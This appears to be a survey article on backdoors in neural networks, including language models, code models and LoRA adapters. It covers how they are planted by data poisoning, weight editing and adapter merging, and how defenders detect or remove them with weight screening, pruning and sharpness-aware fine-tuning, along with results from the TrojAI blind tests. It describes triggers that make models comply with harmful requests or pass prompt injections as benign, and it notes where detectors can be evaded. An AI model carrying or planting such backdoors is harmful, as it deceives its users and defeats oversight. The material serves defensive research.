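# Detecting and removing neural-network backdoors with weight analysis and sharpness-aware fine-tuning, and where both fail

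## What a backdoor is and what sharpness means

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, word or feature. The trigger makes the model do what the attacker chose, such as give a wrong label, produce nonsense or answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The rest of the time, the model works as its user expects. Backdoors mainly threaten people who use models they did not train, because these users rarely see the training data and their ordinary tests contain no triggers. They have two defences that work on the finished model. They can screen its weights for traces of a backdoor, and they can retrain it briefly to try to erase one.

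Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, but first they added doctored copies of some training photographs, in which a yellow square the size of a Post-it note covered part of a stop sign and the label read "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored copies. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer without a clean network for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph,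 it shows that a trigger can be a physical object.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained an extract of normal text, then the trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team chose gibberish, a fairly harmless target, partly because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when trigger words followed the request and to refuse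 otherwise.

### How a backdoor gets in

In both examples, the attacker poisons the training data with samples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns the pairing along with everything else. The attacker needs no access to the model or the machines that train it, so text gathered from the public web is a concern.

An attacker who controls the training run has more freedom. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The trainer can poison the data, change the learning rate or batch size, and even set weights by hand.

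Direct changes to weights can also replace training altogether. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, describe a method called BadEdit. It treats one block of a language model as a store of keys and values, and rewrites an entry so that an unusual token retrieves the attacker's output. BadEdit needed 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and on two older models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters it often worked nearly every time. (An attacker can hide a backdoor in the network's architecture too. TrojAI left that route aside, because a recipient can compare the architecture with the published design.)

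The remaining route is a shared adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a large model by training relatively few parameters. It freezes the base model's weights and learns an update ΔW = BA for selected weight matrices W, where B and A are thin matrices. A full update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains a million numbers. At rank 16, B is 1,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 1,000, so the adapter stores only 32,000 numbers for that matrix. Anyone with the base model can download the small adapter file, add BA to W (usually scaled by a fixed factor) and run the result.

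People share a very large number of such files, and few check what they download. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built an adapter that a cautious developer might want. It flags prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model's instructions. To 546 clean training examples he added 25 in which the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" preceded an injection labelled as benign. When that phrase came first, the adapter classified all 60 test injections as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poison. The perfect score comes from a single training run on a small model, but runs with 23 or 24 poisoned examples averaged above 90% over three random seeds, so the result is not due to chance.

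An attacker doesn't have to train the useful part. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the LoRATK attack, which merges a backdoored adapter with a benign one. The merged adapter keeps both the backdoor and the benign skill, and none of the defences that LoRATK's developers tried against it worked.

Reese and colleagues looked for backdoors outside the laboratory by running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is weak evidence that such attacks are absent, because the detectors miss backdoors even in controlled tests. The result does mean that nearly all the measurements in this field come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

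### Fine-tuning as attack and as remedy

Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Lelle's adapter acquired its backdoor this way. A defender can also fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without triggers, to try to weaken the backdoor.

Training a backdoored network on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US network on clean Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% when the trigger was present, so the backdoor still reduced accuracy on a task it wasn't built for. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The backdoor weakened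 slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into training.

Nobody was trying to remove a backdoor in those cases, but *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning for that purpose. The backdoor was in an image classifier, and its trigger was a whole picture blended faintly into the input. Fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training set. The trigger worked on 97.71% of images before fine-tuning and 82.22% afterwards.

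### What the defender holds

A defender always has the model's weights, but other resources vary. In Zhu and colleagues' setting, the defender also has a small amount of clean data but not the full training set. Lelle's adapter user has the adapter, the base model and a description of the task, can run any input, and may have a trustworthy adapter for the same task to compare. Defenders could test for a backdoor directly if they knew the trigger, but they almost never know it or the target behaviour, or have the data used to train the model to connect the two.

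Weight screening assumes that planting a backdoor leaves a statistical trace in the parameters, which a detector can recognise without running the model. Access to reference models and to the base model matters a great deal. The detector learns what the trace looks like from reference models known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI supplied its research teams with many of these in early rounds, but with only one clean and one backdoored example in some later rounds. The base model helps because networks trained from scratch start from different random weights and end up far apart even without a backdoor. If the defender knows which base the attacker fine-tuned, subtracting its weights leaves only the weight update ΔW, and Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier. A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction because the file contains only the update.

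### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly. Both are high after a successful attack, and a successful removal lowers ASR while leaving clean accuracy unchanged. ASR may stay above zero even when no backdoor remains, because a clean model's mistakes sometimes match what the attacker wanted. Lelle measured an ASR of 1.7%, or one test input out of 60, on an adapter with no backdoor.

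Detectors need different measures because they judge whole models. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector flags as backdoored. When backdoors are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 carry a backdoor, and a detector catches all 10 with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also flags about 50 clean models, so five out of six alarms are false. Networks also learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as an association between cows and grass, and these can look much like planted triggers. False positives from such shortcuts and ordinary misclassification errors were a persistent nuisance throughout TrojAI.

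Most detectors output a score and flag a model as suspect if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. ROC-AUC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models flagged, which is the false-positive rate. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

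TrojAI first ranked its teams by cross-entropy, which severely penalizes confident wrong probabilities, and found that the teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. It then switched to ROC-AUC, but a user can't tell from a good ROC-AUC where to set the threshold for the next model.

### Loss, gradient and sharpness

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Most are weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives from the layer before. The vector w lists all the parameters. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on a given set of examples. The gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. Near a minimum, the gradient is close to zero, so the steps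 become tiny.

This partly explains why the removal above failed. A backdoored model already fits clean data well, so its clean loss is low and the gradient is small. Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients during ordinary fine-tuning and found no marked difference between neurons tied to the backdoor and the rest. The gradients were small throughout the last convolutional layer, so the weights there hardly moved.

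The gradient describes the slope at the current weights. Sharpness describes what happens a short distance away. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define it as

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all perturbations ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ε is a small change to the weights, ‖ε‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ρ is a radius that the user chooses. Foret and colleagues found 0.05 to be a good default for ρ. Sharpness is the largest possible rise in loss from moving the weights a distance of at most ρ.

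For example, a model with one weight w might have the loss L(w) = ½aw², where a sets how steeply the curve bends. The minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is zero. Moving the weight from there by ε raises the loss to ½aε², which is largest at the edge of the permitted range, ε = ±ρ. The sharpness at the minimum is therefore ½aρ². With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.005 for a = 1 and 0.5 for a = 100. The loss and gradient at the minimum don't reflect this hundredfold difference, because both are zero for either curve. Away from the minimum, the slope also contributes, and the sharpness is aρ|w| + ½aρ².

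With more than one weight, the direction of the move matters. Suppose there are two weights and the loss is ½(100w₁² + w₂²), again at its minimum and with ρ = 0.1. The worst move is entirely along w₁ and raises the loss by 0.5, while a move of the same length in a random direction raises it by about 0.25 on average. Researchers call both quantities sharpness, and *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) notes that the worst-case version is an upper bound on the average one. Published sharpness values are comparable only if they use the same definition and radius.

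Foret and colleagues developed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to help models do better on new data by training for low loss across a whole neighbourhood of weights. SAM was later used against backdoors. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data, but computes each step's gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, so that the steps are large enough to shift weights that ordinary fine-tuning leaves almost untouched. The defender has to compute this loss on clean data because the triggered inputs are missing. Low sharpness on clean data therefore doesn't directly measure the backdoor, and any effect on ASR depends on the backdoor sharing weights that training on the clean loss can change.

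## Screening a full network by its weights

A defender who has only the suspect network can still compare its parts with one another. In a classifier, the output classes are the obvious choice, because most backdoors send every triggered input to a single target class. Planting the backdoor strengthens the target class in a way that ordinary training does not, and the difference may show in that class's weights.

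### Comparing classes in the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, turned this idea into a test. Most of a classifier's layers serve to convert an input x into a list of numbers, the features z. The final layer holds a row of weights W_i for each class i and gives that class the score W_i·z, usually plus a constant b_i, the bias. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities ŷ_i. During training, one example changes each row as follows:

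W_i ← W_i + η(y_i − ŷ_i)z

Here η is the learning rate, and y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for the rest. Over a clean training run, the row for stop signs therefore accumulates positive multiples of stop-sign features and negative multiples of the features of other classes.

Poisoned examples break this pattern for the target class. They come from every class but all carry the target's label, and a small trigger leaves most of the original picture's features in place. Training on them therefore adds positive multiples of features from every class to the target row. Most image classifiers pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so these additions can only raise the row's weights. The target row should end up with an unusually high average weight.

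To measure how far the top row stands out, Fields and colleagues borrowed the statistic of Dixon's Q test, an old test for a single outlier in a small sample. They averaged the weights in each row and calculated

Q = (highest average − second-highest average) / (highest average − lowest average).

Suppose the rows of a five-class network average −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.08. Then Q is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. If the last average were 0.02, Q would be 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. The defender needs no reference models, because published tables for Dixon's test give the cut-off. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence, and the outlying row's class is the likely target.

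In an early trial, Fields and colleagues ran the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. It worked well when the trigger was a small coloured polygon. A threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, although a defender without labelled models would not have known to choose 0.38. Triggers that applied an Instagram filter to the whole picture were harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 9%, the paper gives the share of backdoored models missed as 16.3% in its table of error rates but 2% in its text. A filter alters every feature of the picture, so the assumption that the original features survive is less plausible. Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

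The test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error on German traffic signs. The triggers ranged from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels. The target row stood out whether the target class had 210 training pictures or 2,250, so a surplus of examples for that class did not explain the result.

The researchers also examined models attacked with TrojanNN, which takes a trained network, designs a trigger to excite a few influential neurons and retrains only part of the network. The target row was a clear outlier in the face and speech recognition models. In an age-estimation model, the attack also raised the target row's average, but that row had started unusually low and did not become the highest. The test misses such a rise because it compares each class only with the others in the same network.

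### Why the row average often fails

The row-average test did worse in a much larger re-test by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. They ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, and tuned its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, which should have helped it. It caught 64.08% of the backdoored models and flagged 11.43% of the clean ones. The table also gives the results of DFBScanner, a detector the same team built to replace the row-average test.

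| Dataset | Classes | Row-average test: caught / false positives | DFBScanner: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 15% / 45.5% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 56.67% / 7.58% | 88.33% / 1.52% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 75.69% / 8.97% | 99.03% / 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 200 | 42.5% / 4.55% | 97.86% / 2.27% |

The MNIST row is based on only 42 models. Network architecture made an equally large difference. In a separate set of models with patch triggers, the row-average test detected all 72 backdoored GoogleNets and none of the 72 backdoored PreactResNet-18s.

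Yu and colleagues explain the misses by writing the features of a triggered input as f(x) + δ, where f(x) are the features of the original picture and δ is the change that the trigger makes. The network chooses the target t over another class j by a margin Δ if

(W_t − W_j)·f(x) + (W_t − W_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

If the image's true class is j, the first term is normally negative, so training has to make the other two large enough to outweigh it. It can do this by raising the whole target row, only the few weights that align with δ, or the bias b_t. The last two changes may barely move the row's average. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had an ordinary row average but the largest bias of any class.

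DFBScanner therefore calculates up to 62 statistics for every class, including the mean, spread and length of its row, its bias, and the row's similarity to the other rows. It combines these into one score per class, compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models, and flags the model as backdoored if the two differ too much. In the re-test of 1,410 models, it caught 97.17% of the backdoored ones with a false-positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

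DFBScanner needs reference models to achieve this improvement. Its developers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and set the thresholds. When they calibrated it on a random half of the attack types, it still caught 88% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and more than 96% on the other datasets, so it does not need examples of every attack. In another trial, they looked for outliers in a mostly clean collection of downloaded models, without using reference models. With three backdoored models for each architecture, they found 17 of 18 on CIFAR-10 and flagged none of 126 clean ones. That procedure requires many models with the same architecture and task. DFBScanner was much weaker on one small convolutional network, where it caught 66% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, and its developers acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can easily evade it.

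In a companion paper by largely the same team, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that some architectures, including PreactResNet-18, pass negative as well as positive features to the final layer. Adding such features to a row need not raise its average, which would be consistent with the 72 misses. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 has non-negative features and the test caught only one of 32 patch backdoors in it on CIFAR-10.

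The argument also requires that the final layer was trained on the poisoned labels. An attacker can instead plant the backdoor in a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that produces the features, and leave the user to train the last layers on clean data. In that setting the row-average test caught 3 of 120 backdoored classifiers. The companion paper's own detector caught 119 of them by feeding random feature vectors into the last layers and checking whether one class attracted too many. The last layers therefore did carry a trace of the backdoor, but the row averages did not reveal it. (Because this detector runs part of the model, it is not weight screening in the strict sense.)

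### Language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same trace in models trained to judge whether a program is safe or vulnerable, or whether two pieces of code are clones. The researchers poisoned 2–5% of the training data, using dead code, such as a check that always passes, or renamed variables as triggers. Most of the backdoors were strong. On clone detection, for example, the dead-code trigger worked at least 97% of the time in every model.

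The researchers plotted the distribution of final-layer weights for the target class and the other class in 27 backdoored models. The target class's curve did not shift to the right in any of them. To make the backdoor show up in these weights, they then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the final layer, so that only this layer could learn the backdoor. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 61–74% of inputs, but the curves still showed no major shift.

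Hussain and colleagues suggest that a large model spreads the backdoor over more weights and that a subtle code trigger needs smaller changes than an image filter. The experiment with frozen weights counts against the first explanation, since only the final layer could change. These results don't show whether the Q test works, because both tasks have only two classes. The second-highest average is therefore also the lowest, and Q equals 1 for every model, clean or backdoored, so the researchers had to judge the plots by eye. A review, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), describes another negative result from Hussain and colleagues, who compared clean and backdoored versions of the code model CodeBERT in a separate study and found no significant differences in the weights and biases of its attention layers.

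### Pruning the most sensitive channels

The final layer is a small part of a network, and a trigger must pass through all the earlier layers to reach it. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined those earlier layers and tried to remove the backdoor without first deciding whether there was one. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of maps called channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the layer's input. Because a trigger has to change the network's answer even when it is only a tiny patch, Zheng and colleagues reasoned that the channels that respond to it must be unusually sensitive to changes in the input.

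The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a function g, it is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If L is 5, changing the input by a distance of 1 can change the output by at most 5. The exact constant of a deep network is hard to calculate, but the weights give an upper bound. A layer with weight matrix W can lengthen a change by at most its spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. A ReLU never lengthens a change. For channel k of layer l, whose own weights are w_k, the factors multiply:

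Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W⁽¹⁾) × σ(W⁽²⁾) × … × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

All the channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so ranking the channels requires only their own weights. Zheng and colleagues arranged each channel's weights as a matrix and used its spectral norm as an approximation. In every layer, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms and zeroed the weights of any channel whose norm exceeded μ + u·s. The only setting is u, which they set to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

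For example, suppose 99 of a layer's 100 channels have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 3. The mean is 1.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.2, so with u = 3 the threshold is about 1.62 and the rule prunes the channel with norm 3. If 20 channels had a norm of 3, the mean would be 1.4, the standard deviation 0.8 and the threshold 3.8, so the rule would prune nothing. With u = 3, the rule can never remove a group of channels with equally raised norms if the group makes up a tenth or more of an otherwise uniform layer. The method therefore depends on the backdoor enlarging the weights of only a few channels.

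To check the link between norms and backdoors, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. A defender would need the trigger to repeat this measurement, but can compute the bound from the weights alone.

Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the pruning lowered the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 clean images left an average ASR of 36.07% on the same attacks. Over seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet, pruning lowered the average ASR from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. The most resistant attack on both datasets gives every image its own trigger, and its ASR after pruning was 9.88% on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet. The whole procedure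 took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The method's developers produced all these figures, and u is harder to choose than they suggest. They found that values between 3 and 4 worked across several architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other networks. A defender with clean data could lower u until accuracy began to fall, but the method's appeal is that it needs no data. The margin for error was smallest against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters pictures of the target class but keeps their correct labels. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this attack raises the channel norms less than others do. At one of the three poisoning rates they tried, it still had an ASR of about 10% after pruning.

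A later attack, introduced in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), did better, keeping a high ASR at most values of u that left the model usable. Other kinds of pruning can fail too. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested four pruning defences, and two existing attacks kept an ASR above 60% against three of them. However, every attack in that comparison failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence.

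### Learning the trace from reference models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the size, or norm, of a network's weight matrices reveals a backdoor. Among image classifiers from TrojAI, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. A random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, correctly classified 64% of unseen models when given the norms of all the individual matrices. The norms therefore contained some information about the backdoor, but no simple rule such as "larger means backdoored" could extract it.

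The defender can learn a rule for detecting backdoors from examples. They take clean and backdoored reference models with the same architecture as the suspect and write out each model's weights as one long vector. They then check whether a flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates the clean models from the backdoored ones. The method assumes that planting a backdoor moves certain weights in the same direction across models. The defender doesn't need to know which weights these are or why they move.

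The procedure has several steps:

1. Divide each weight tensor (the block of numbers that makes up one layer's weights or biases) by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale don't dominate. If all the models come from a common base model, also subtract the base's weights. Subtraction alone would shift every model by the same amount and leave the groups exactly as separable as before, but Huster and colleagues found it effective in combination with normalisation.
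2. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors that best distinguish unseen models. Otherwise a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a layer of 64 informative ones.
3. Score each remaining weight by its ROC-AUC as a detector on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose values lie furthest from 0.5. A low value is as useful as a high one, because it means that the weight is consistently smaller in backdoored models.
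4. Fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds up the results with a constant to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of a backdoor, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Networks may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the defender has perhaps a few hundred reference models. A classifier can therefore easily find a boundary that fits the reference models by chance. Using fewer weights reduces this risk, as does penalizing large coefficients. Huster and colleagues tuned this penalty on held-out models.

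### Why the order of neurons matters

The vectors are comparable only if each position has the same meaning in every model, which is usually not true of networks trained from different random starting weights. For example, a network might have one input x, three hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight and applies a ReLU. The output multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the three products. If the incoming weights are (1, 2, 6) and the outgoing weights are (5, 4, 1), the output for x = 1 is 5·1 + 4·2 + 1·6 = 19.

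Moving the third neuron to the front, together with its outgoing weight, changes the incoming weights to (6, 1, 2) and the outgoing weights to (1, 5, 4). The output is 1·6 + 5·1 + 4·2 = 19. The two networks give the same output for every x because they add the same three terms in a different order. Three neurons have six possible orders, and a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

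Suppose that every backdoored network has the incoming weights 1, 2 and 6, and every clean one has 2, 3 and 4, in any order. A classifier trained on (1, 2, 6) might learn that a large third weight means a backdoor, and then label (6, 1, 2) as clean. More training data wouldn't fix this for a linear classifier, which multiplies the weight in each position by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Over all six orders, the weight in each position averages 3 in both groups. The average score is therefore the same in both groups, so no threshold can separate all the backdoored networks from all the clean ones.

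Sorting the weights by size solves the problem. Every backdoored network becomes (1, 2, 6) and every clean one becomes (2, 3, 4), so the rule "third weight above 5" separates them perfectly. Huster and colleagues flatten each tensor into a list and sort it, so the first position always holds the smallest weight and the last holds the largest, regardless of neuron order.

Sorting improved detection much more on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where all the networks started from random weights. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small digit classifier, from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer trained on traffic signs, and from 0.71 to 1.0 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. These are averages over models that Huster and colleagues held back from the labelled training set, because the organisers had not released the labels for the official test set.

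A ResNet on CIFAR-100 scored 1.0 even without sorting, so a linear classifier can sometimes work when neurons are unaligned. The three-neuron example suggests a possible reason. The weights in each group add up to 9, but if a backdoor changed that total, a classifier with equal coefficients could detect it regardless of the neurons' order.

Sorting a tensor also discards which neurons its values connect, so two networks that compute different functions can look identical afterwards. When all the models come from the same pretrained base, their neurons mostly stay in the same order, so sorting has little to correct. In a TrojAI round on question-answering models of this kind, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

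### Competition scores and their limits

Huster and colleagues submitted the unsorted version, with tensor normalisation and subtraction of the base model, to six TrojAI rounds that were open in 2024. The organisers' server scored it on models the entrants could not see. The table compares its ROC-AUC with that of the best competing entry.

| TrojAI round | Task | Linear weight classification | Best competing entry |
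|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues report that they ran one method on all six rounds, while competitors generally tailored their entries to each one. The method's scores in five of the rounds are impressive, given that it uses no knowledge of images, text or games.

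In round 13, the organisers gave the test models different triggers and a different distribution from the training models, and the method's score fell almost to that of guessing. The only entry to score above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor and so does not rely on the weights of other models. A defender who builds reference models must guess how an unknown attacker works, and a wrong guess may cause a similar drop in performance.

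Some mismatches do less damage. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark. They fitted the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0. But both groups of models came from the same team, architectures and dataset, so the mismatch was much milder than a defender would face with a stranger's model.

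The method also needs enough reference models for each architecture and task, generally about 50. An earlier TrojAI round on language tasks supplied only about 23 for each combination, and many of the detectors performed poorly. After the organisers released more models, Huster and colleagues retrained the detectors and reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detectors did better on the smaller language models than on RoBERTa, the most complex of the three. This fits an earlier conjecture that a network with more capacity than its task requires can learn a backdoor with little visible change to its weights, whereas adding one to a network with no spare capacity requires a trade-off. If the conjecture is right, this kind of screening will be least reliable on the largest models.

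## What blind tests of weight screening found

Most of the figures so far come from researchers who chose the models they tested their own detectors on. They knew which attacks to expect and could adjust a detector after seeing its results. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, gave these two jobs to different groups. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research for the US intelligence agencies, contracted university and company teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained the models and withheld the test models from those teams. Reese and colleagues published the programme's results in January 2026.

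### How the tests worked

Each round covered one kind of task, and NIST split the round's models into three sets. It published a labelled training set, which teams could use to build and calibrate their detectors, and scored the detectors on a sealed test set. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so NIST used a second sealed set, the holdout, to check whether they had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

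Each team submitted its detector as a software container, which NIST ran on isolated machines without internet access. The detector had to return a probability of a backdoor for every model without human help. If NIST had sent the models to the teams, people might have studied the outputs by hand. Unlike in most tests that developers run themselves, teams could not leave out difficult models or choose a threshold after seeing the answers, and competing detectors were tested on the same models.

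NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the rounds and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models. Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. In a reinforcement-learning round, an agent crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding squares of lava. If it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, the backdoor made it walk into them.

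The organisers also had to prevent detectors from simply picking out badly trained models, so they required the models to be highly accurate and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor.

Besides ROC-AUC, the leaderboard reported cross-entropy, for which lower is better. A detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor scores 0.69. In the early rounds, a team needed half that value, 0.345, or lower to pass the round.

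### Scores by round

Reese and colleagues describe several general-purpose weight-screening detectors besides Huster and colleagues' linear weight classification, and give scores by round for two of them. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated statistics for each layer or channel, such as the mean, norm, rank and largest singular values, and trained a standard classifier on them. SRI International summarised each layer's weights and eigenvalues as 100-bin histograms, then trained a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

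The main alternative was trigger inversion, which requires running the model. The detector uses gradients to adjust a pattern until adding it to ordinary inputs changes the model's answer. If a small pattern does this on many inputs, it may be the trigger. The table compares the ROC-AUC of ICSI's and SRI's weight screening with the best score that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

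| Round | Task | ICSI weight screening | SRI weight screening | Best under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Several text tasks | – | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | – | – |
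| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | – | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

In the first eight rounds, which covered images and text, the best trigger-inversion score was always between 0.91 and 0.95.

SRI's weight-screening scores come from leaderboard submissions. Reese and colleagues don't state which models ICSI's scores come from, but a separate analysis by the evaluation team gives similar averages for ICSI's better leaderboard entries: 0.96 in round 12, 0.72 in round 13, 0.92 in round 15 and 0.99 in round 17. The two reinforcement-learning scores in the last column also need caution, because the detector SRI describes for those rounds measures how small changes in what the agent observes affect its decisions, and learns from known examples how backdoored agents differ, without reconstructing a trigger.

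Trigger inversion clearly outperformed ICSI's and SRI's weight screening in rounds 9, 10, 11 and 13. But linear weight classification matched trigger inversion in round 10 and beat it in round 11, with 0.99 against 0.86. Weight screening can therefore be the better method when the reference models closely resemble the suspect models.

According to the Purdue University team, which built the winning trigger-inversion detector, round 10 suited detectors trained on reference models because it used only two network designs and one dataset. Round 13 removed that advantage by using several datasets and more designs. Linear weight classification did little better than guessing in round 13, while Purdue's score was 0.93, compared with 0.95 in round 10. The evaluation team found that the background pictures and the number, size and colour of the triggers affected the entries from ICSI and SRI but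 had little effect on Purdue's.

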